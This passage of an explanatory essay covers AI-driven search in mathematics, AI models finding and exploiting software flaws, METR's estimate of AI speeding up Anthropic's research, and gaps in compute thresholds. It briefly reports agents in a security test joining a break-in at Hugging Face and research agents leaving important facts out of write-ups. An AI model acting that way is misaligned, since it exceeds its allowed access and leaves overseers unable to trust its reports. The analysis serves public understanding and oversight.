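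A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so a search that keeps whatever passes will keep both a five-page proof with a reusable idea and a 250,000-page proof by cases. Selecting for insight would take another evaluator, which might give higher scores to shorter proofs or to methods that also solve other problems. That evaluator would measure insight much less accurately than a proof checker measures validity.

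The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI proofs lack understanding. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding". Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central part of the construction achieved, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Models may therefore both cause the delay between having a proof and understanding it and help shorten that delay.

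Success in mathematics is also hard to forecast. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the physicist Matt von Hippel explains why he challenged AI companies to do an extremely long particle physics calculation rather than prove a theorem. He could judge how hard the calculation was because researchers knew in principle how to do it, but nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. Claude completed the calculation about a month after he issued the challenge.

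The delay in understanding matters more when a proof comes with something people can use. The October release includes faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and for finding matchings in networks. If the proof behind such an algorithm is correct, the algorithm works as soon as someone programs it, even if no one understands why.

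## Finding software flaws: how a dangerous ability appeared

Breaking into a computer also works whether or not anyone understands why. Most break-ins use a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owners never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to take control of the machine. Brute force has long been used to find flaws, both by defenders who want to fix them and by attackers who want to exploit them.

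### Random input

Fuzzing means feeding a program random input and watching for crashes. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990), in *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities*, trace the idea to a stormy night when one of them was using a computer over a phone line. Rain on the line added stray characters to the commands, and the researchers were surprised to see these crash programs. They then tried random characters deliberately and crashed between 25% and 33% of the utility programs on every version of Unix they tested.

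Fifteen years later, Miller, Cooksey and Moore still called their technique "simple, or even simplistic" in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*. It works because each attempt takes almost no computing time and a computer can easily detect a crash.

Random input rarely finds flaws that need an unusual coincidence. If a program fails only when one eight-byte number has a particular value, a fuzzer trying a million random inputs per second would take more than half a million years on average to trigger the failure. Modern fuzzers do better by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the program and varying those, but they still miss flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone undetected for 16 years in widely used video software, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

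Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found that flaw. A language model can read a program, work out where a mistake might be, and run the program to check. Each attempt takes far more computation than testing a random input but is far more likely to succeed.

### An ability Anthropic did not aim for

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and software developers, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

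Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. The training may still have included some security exercises. But Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was finishing a similar model at the same time, which is easier to explain by general progress than by a special trick at Anthropic.

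General progress can itself depend on insight. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic attributes an unusually large rise in the model's overall capabilities to specific advances by human researchers. It says earlier models gave those researchers no meaningful help.

The direction of progress was predictable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tracked these skills since 2023, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

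The timing was much less predictable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone who extended the trend would have expected this level of skill around November.

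Anthropic's own expectations were also too low in at least one case. In 2025 its researchers measured how much money models could steal, in simulation, from programs that manage cryptocurrency. The amount was doubling every 1.1 months, and they expected the growth to level off eventually. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found that the growth had since sped up to a doubling every 0.7 months.

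### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found that one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on the video software cost about $10,000. In another test, the model turned known flaws into an exploit that took full control of a machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000.

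A thousand attempts is very few by the standards of fuzzing. These searches look more like the work behind OpenAI's mathematical proofs, which seem to have come from a moderate number of very good attempts. The researchers also had copies of the model work on different parts of a program, so the copies were less likely to find the same flaw hundreds of times.

The evaluator was excellent too, because most of the flaws involved errors in how a program uses memory, which existing tools detect automatically. Anthropic sent the developers of one browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

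Chemists can't check a molecule's toxicity instantly, the way a program can check a software flaw. In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that a drug-design program, rewarded for toxicity, had listed thousands of candidate molecules. Critics replied that this list did not amount to a weapon, because the program had only predicted toxicity and nobody had made or tested the molecules.

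### Better attempts

To separate the quality of attempts from their number, we can compare models that had the same number of attempts or the same amount of time. Anthropic's system card and Cheng and colleagues provide several such comparisons. The last column estimates how many attempts Opus 4.6 would need to match one attempt by Mythos Preview, if its attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed:

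| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% | 2 |
| Write an exploit for a known flaw within two hours | 1.7% | 17.5% | 11 |
| Gain at least partial control, starting from a known browser crash | 15.2% | 84.0% | 11 |
| Gain full control in the same browser test | 0.8% | 72.4% | 160 |

The numbers in the last column are probably too low, because repeated attempts help least with the flaws that are hardest to exploit.

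The last two rows come from the same 250 attempts by each model. An attacker usually needs every step to work, as in the earlier example of a ten-step break-in, so the larger jump in full control is a real increase in danger. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that Anthropic designed and ran this test and switched off some of the browser's defences.

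The jump also depended heavily on two flaws, which nearly every successful attempt used. After Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts but full control in only 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's chapter on security. Its 181 successes in the original test are therefore much weaker evidence of a general skill than 181 different exploits would be.

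Another test covered about 7,000 starting points in publicly available software, with one run on each. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs with up-to-date security fixes, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos Preview was clearly more likely to succeed on each run, but Opus 4.6's true success rate could still have been as high as one in 2,300, so a much larger search with it might have worked.

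The improvement did not require new kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues describe writing exploits as mostly mechanical because it combines well-understood techniques, though the model sometimes combined them in new ways. A developer of one benchmark and another expert had discussed a plan and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out through persistence, which had also made existing ideas practical in some of the mathematical proofs.

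It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 large organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the number of attempts also rose. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. We don't know how much searching each model did, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from better attempts and how much from more attempts.

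Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security company AISLE says that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used as examples, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

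Even comparing models over an equal number of attempts doesn't fully separate quality from quantity, because a single long run includes many guesses and tests. In outside testing, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could use, so part of its advantage may come from using a long run well.

### Many more attempts

The number of software flaws recorded worldwide has risen sharply. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in the main public catalogue by 13 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Another tracker counted slightly fewer in 2026. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI.

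Only a small part of the increase is directly linked to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits the company with 442 of the year's entries, or about 0.5%. This count leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software and fixed without announcing them, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes. Still, it suggests that most of the rise came from many people searching with many tools rather than from one exceptional model.

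The totals also overstate how much searching has changed. According to the Zero Day Clock, which tracks flaws and their use by attackers, the count grew partly because more organisations can now add entries to the catalogue. Nobody has published the number of searches behind the total, so the total can't show whether the average search became more successful or people ran more searches.

Attackers have used only about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed steady. But the total has doubled, so about twice as many flaws have been exploited, roughly 1,400 compared with 670. Google, which counts differently, recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that developers have already announced and fixed, possibly with AI's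 help. Attackers can use an announced fix to locate the flaw, which lets them skip most of the search.

In July 2026, about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a security test joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

### Checking and fixing

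Finding flaws has become much easier than dealing with them. By 2 November, Mythos Preview and its successors had flagged 37,966 possible flaws through Anthropic's programme. Anthropic lists some of these in a public ledger, where VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) notes that Anthropic had blamed the delay on how few findings people could check by hand.

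The number of fixes may be higher than the ledger shows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later Anthropic count of 629 fixes among 5,087 flaws. By either count, most of the reported flaws had no confirmed fix.

Automatic checks are also less useful for deciding whether a flaw matters. Reviewers examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, according to Anthropic's May update on the project. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were serious. Results can be much worse when nobody reviews the findings first. By November, curl's lead maintainer had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's automated scanner. Of those 25, 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor.

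Different searches are also finding the same flaws more often. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. Developers have traditionally had 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says this assumption no longer holds. From January 2027, the company will give developers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

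## Automated research at Anthropic: more attempts, better choices and what might go unforeseen

Anthropic credited the advances behind Mythos Preview to human researchers and said that earlier models had not meaningfully helped them. Six months later, its newer models were helping a great deal, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, but they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

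Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. Readers must therefore take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR took no payment for the work. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's contribution.

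### How much faster

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, so it may not hold for more open-ended work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios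 from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

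A single jump can also look like a faster trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculated that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train and was larger than Anthropic's previous models. If so, progress might slow down again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

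METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI would account for a rise to 1.8 times the earlier rate. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and METR's reasons for its figure are redacted.

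### Labour and computing power

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than twice as much work, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Software progress means getting more capability from the same training compute. Labour includes the work of both people and AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a fourfold uplift in labour would mean AI assistance was as useful to the company as having its technical employees work four times as fast without AI, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

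The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles progress. Increasing only one of them is much less effective:

| Rate of software progress | Labour needed if compute stays on its old trend | R&D compute needed if labour stays on its old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 times | 3.5 times | 4.7 times |
| 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 7.7 times |
| 3 times | 7.4 times | 11.5 times |
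| 4 times | 12.4 times | 21.8 times |

METR's estimate concerns overall capability, which depends on training compute as well as software. If training compute is growing no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose software used to contribute s to each year's progress and training compute contributed c. To double the total while c stays the same, software must contribute 2s + c. Software progress must then be 2.5 times as fast as before if c was half of s, and three times as fast if they were equal.

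Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also arrives at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight and calculates that AI must have multiplied labour by about 4 to 9. The estimate rises to roughly ten after allowing for ideas having become harder to find.

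This figure is very sensitive to METR's. If labour alone supplied the acceleration, the formula implies that overall progress at 1.3 times the old rate would need only about twice the labour, while progress at three times the old rate would need 12 to 19 times as much.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure to Cotra's. In informal emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

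The amount of code gives another estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that an eightfold increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. By the formula, doubling labour speeds up software progress by only 46%, so the evidence from code is consistent with both Cotra's estimate and a much smaller one.

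### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. AI companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. But when progress speeds up, the easy improvements run out sooner, and companies must expand their research effort faster too.

For example, suppose a year of progress at the old rate made further improvements twice as hard to find, and the company doubled its research effort each year to compensate. At twice the old rate, improvements become four times as hard to find each year. To keep up that rate, the company needs twice its usual effort at the start and four times its usual effort a year later. If the extra effort comes from labour alone, the uplift has to rise from 3.5 to 12.4. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same acceleration takes more and more help from AI.

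The main disagreement about what comes next is whether AI can keep providing that help. Better software produces better models, which do more research. If each improvement adds more to AI's research output than to the difficulty of the next improvement, progress keeps speeding up, like the chain reaction in the Chicago pile. If it adds less, the acceleration fades unless more people and chips make up the difference.

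*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts: some expect several years of progress within one year, while others think harder problems or a shortage of computing power would stop the feedback loop. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

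The formula may also describe past progress badly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress could change by almost a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Epoch also suggests that most of the gains may have come from better data and a handful of changes that help more as training compute grows. If so, the number of new ideas is a poor measure of progress.

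### How much of the credit belongs to AI

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that R&D compute explains much of it. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much computing power, because researchers can't tell which ideas work without testing them. Software progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

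On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this increase and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute. Tripling software progress takes 7.4 times the labour if compute stays on its old trend, but only three times as much if compute triples as well.

Tadepalli describes what Anthropic had good reason to do, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic did it. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. It may have been able to afford more chips, since Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But a company that can't get enough new chips has to take them from training or customers, and each additional chip it takes costs it more. According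 to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI would account for 80% if every doubling of R&D compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive.

METR's figure and Tadepalli's may both be right, because "due to AI" has two meanings. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI caused both the extra labour and the extra experiments, in the sense that neither would have happened without it. But the acceleration still depended on the chips. With three times the labour and no additional compute, software progress would be only 1.8 times as fast as before.

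### More attempts or better taste?

The labour term in the formula doesn't distinguish between trying more ideas and choosing better ones. Most of what Anthropic's researchers told METR concerns the number of attempts. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Barlark quotes another who said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and a third who said ideas and compute now limit progress, but code no longer does.

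In these accounts, people still choose the ideas and AI makes them faster to test. How much that helps depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. Ten times as many attempts add little if quality follows a bell curve, but much more if it is heavy-tailed. AI researchers also have a better way to test ideas than drug companies do, because a short training run directly measures whether a change lowers a small model's loss. But small models can be a poor guide to changes that help mainly at large scale. If Epoch is right that a few such changes produced much of the past progress, choosing what to test at large scale may matter more than increasing the number of small experiments.

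There is less evidence that AI has good research taste. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added tasks that depend on judgement to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their abilities on tasks that a computer can check, however, continued to grow exponentially.

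Models may be better at choosing the next experiment in a familiar project than at designing an evaluation. In the speedrun, Claude Fable 5 gained more from each experiment than most other models, partly because it picked the right rejected ideas to test again. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

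A good test of research taste would give models and researchers the history of the same project, let each choose the next experiment, and run both experiments. Asking experts which choice looks better would take less computing power, but it would reward models for agreeing with the experts, so a model with better taste could score badly.

Further acceleration will also take less computing power if it comes from AI choosing better experiments, which gets more out of each chip, than if it comes from more experiments competing for the same chips. If models develop good research taste, a shortage of R&D compute will therefore slow progress less than Tadepalli's split implies.

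### Could automated research produce capabilities no one foresaw?

An automated search improves the score it is given, such as training loss or a benchmark result. The changes it keeps can affect other abilities, including ones that nobody measures. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits arose this way.

The model of imperfect evaluators can be used to estimate how large such side effects could be. Suppose a search tests 1,000 changes to a training method and keeps the one with the best score, which is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the changes' effects on the score have a correlation of 0.5 with their effects on some dangerous ability, the winning change will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in its effect on that ability. That effect has about a 6% chance of being more than 3 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1% for a change picked at random.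 This can happen without anyone aiming for the ability, and researchers won't notice it unless they test for it.

People also see a smaller share of the research as it speeds up. A team that used to read all its results and now runs ten times as many experiments can read only a tenth of them in the same time. Agents can summarise the rest, but the agents in InnovationEval left important facts out of their write-ups.

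Safety tests can miss a new ability because each one measures only what its designers had in mind. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agreed in another post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. METR's results suggest the problem could get worse. If AI multiplies the number of experiments but people still have to design every useful evaluation, testing will fall further behind research.

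Smooth trends are one reason to expect fewer surprises. The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, and that trend is easy to extrapolate. But experts who knew the trends still underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. An average over many tasks also gives little warning of sudden changes in any particular ability.

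A stronger objection is that training large models is expensive. A developer can run thousands of experiments on small models, but most of those models are too weak to be dangerous. It can afford to train very few models at the largest scale, so a search has few chances to produce a dangerous one by accident, and the developer can examine each one closely. However, some changes have their full effect only at large scale, and a single large training run may combine many of them for the first time. Training a finished model further also costs much less than starting again, and it can still bring a large gain, as it did for DeepSeek's R1.

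Agents have also invented very little so far, in InnovationEval or in other tests. An ability that depends on a fundamentally new training method is therefore unlikely to come from agents like these working alone. But Mythos Preview's exploits mostly combined known techniques, so a familiar danger could still arrive early even if agents invent little. On current evidence, that is more likely than a danger of a kind nobody had considered.

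People outside Anthropic are likely to be surprised more often than its staff. Brinsa reports that in August, the public version of an Anthropic document said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's employees can also start using a new model in their research before the public knows it exists.

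Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. These steps could give the public earlier warning that research is speeding up. To learn what that research might be producing by accident, outsiders would also need to know how many experiments agents run, how many of the results people read, and how models perform on dangerous tasks that nobody was trying to make them better at.

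## Compute thresholds: what they catch if progress comes from many small experiments

The main laws on advanced AI base developers' duties on the training compute of each model. They don't require developers to report how many experiments they run.

### The thresholds in force

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced, and classify it as a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Developers have two weeks to notify the European Commission once they know a model will pass the threshold, and they can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model,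 fine its developer or order it off the market, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

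New York will have a similar law from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original version also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed this clause and adopted California's approach.

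Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to spare local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months.

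The Commission itself can change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that lawmakers dropped a plan to let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation.

### What counts as training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out in detail which operations a developer should count, while California's law has only one sentence on the subject.

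| Use of computing power | EU guidelines | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Doesn't count if only people learn from it | Not mentioned |
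| Training the stronger model used for distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

Under the EU's rule on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing power used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. By the same logic, the failed attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning should count too. But a developer that tries 100 training methods and uses the best one counts only the run that produced its model.

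The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exempt computing power that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Automated research makes this exemption harder to apply. If agents run the experiments, read the results and choose the next training method, no human has learned the lesson. Thousands of automated experiments might then count, because the general rule is to include all computing power that contributed to a model's capabilities. It would also be unclear how to divide an experiment's operations among the several models that benefited from it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

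### The arithmetic of small runs

The Commission estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that, it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which gives these figures for some of the experiments in earlier sections:

| Experiment | Operations | Number needed to equal 10²⁵ |
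|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, 85 seconds on eight GPUs | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 37 million |
| NanoGPT speedrun at October's record of 6.7 seconds | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 470 million |
| InnovationEval project, 3,000 GPU-hours | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 2,300 |
| Planned OpenRSI task, about 20,000 GPU-hours | 2.9 × 10²² | 350 |

The numbers in the last column are ten times higher for California's threshold. None of these experiments would come close to either threshold alone, and the laws don't add up compute across separate models. When a search finds a faster way to train, each later attempt also uses less compute, as the first two rows show.

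Large developers could do all of this work quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At the same 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four hours. Much of that capacity serves customers or trains large models, but even a small part of it could run a very large number of experiments that no threshold covers.

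This gap matters less than it might seem, because the findings of small experiments usually become dangerous only when a developer uses them in a large run, which passes the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would be far above both thresholds if the speculative estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP is right. The regulator would know that a large model was coming, but couldn't tell from the compute figure that thousands of experiments had made it much more capable than the last model of the same size.

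Further training of existing models is a more serious gap in the thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 but stayed below both thresholds. DeepSeek built it by further training an existing model, which added only about 18% to the compute already used to train that model.

The EU normally treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Repeating R1's recipe on someone else's model would use far less than that. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A thousand GPUs can do that much computation in about three months.

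### When an idea makes a threshold obsolete

Total R&D compute limits how many experiments a developer can run, so it is the quantity to watch if progress comes from many attempts, but it is much less informative if progress comes from insight. One of the SDPO paper's runs on science questions took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, far too few for a regulator to notice.

A good idea can also bring the compute needed for a dangerous capability below a fixed threshold. At the scale of 2017, switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 77. If an idea saved that much today, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.3 × 10²⁴, well below even the European threshold.

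Small improvements also make fixed compute thresholds obsolete, but more slowly than a large insight would. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss equally capable models trained with less compute. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. A large insight would make it much harder to predict when a threshold will become obsolete.

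As chips get cheaper, ordinary models are trained with more compute, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold would exclude those models, but it would also exclude more efficient models that reach the same capabilities with less compute, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

Changes that help more at larger scale weaken compute thresholds less, because the developers of the largest models gain the most from them. If Epoch AI is right that much of past progress came from such changes, models below the threshold would still improve, but by less than an average efficiency figure suggests.

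### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute thresholds to select models for testing. The test results, rather than compute, should then determine which safety measures a model needs. Training compute roughly tracks capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies.

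LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) likewise supports thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow, but warns that they need regular updates.

How well such a filter works depends on its validity, as in drug screening. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and that both danger and training compute (on a logarithmic scale) follow a bell curve. These are the shares of dangerous models that a regulator would find by testing only the models with the most compute:

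| Correlation between compute and danger | Test the top 1% | Test the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 91% |

A low threshold followed by a cheap first check therefore catches far more than a high threshold followed by heavy duties. This is a reason not to simply raise the EU's threshold, unless the first check is too expensive to apply to more models. A lower correlation makes both low and high thresholds less effective, and the correlation falls when some developers have new ideas that others lack.

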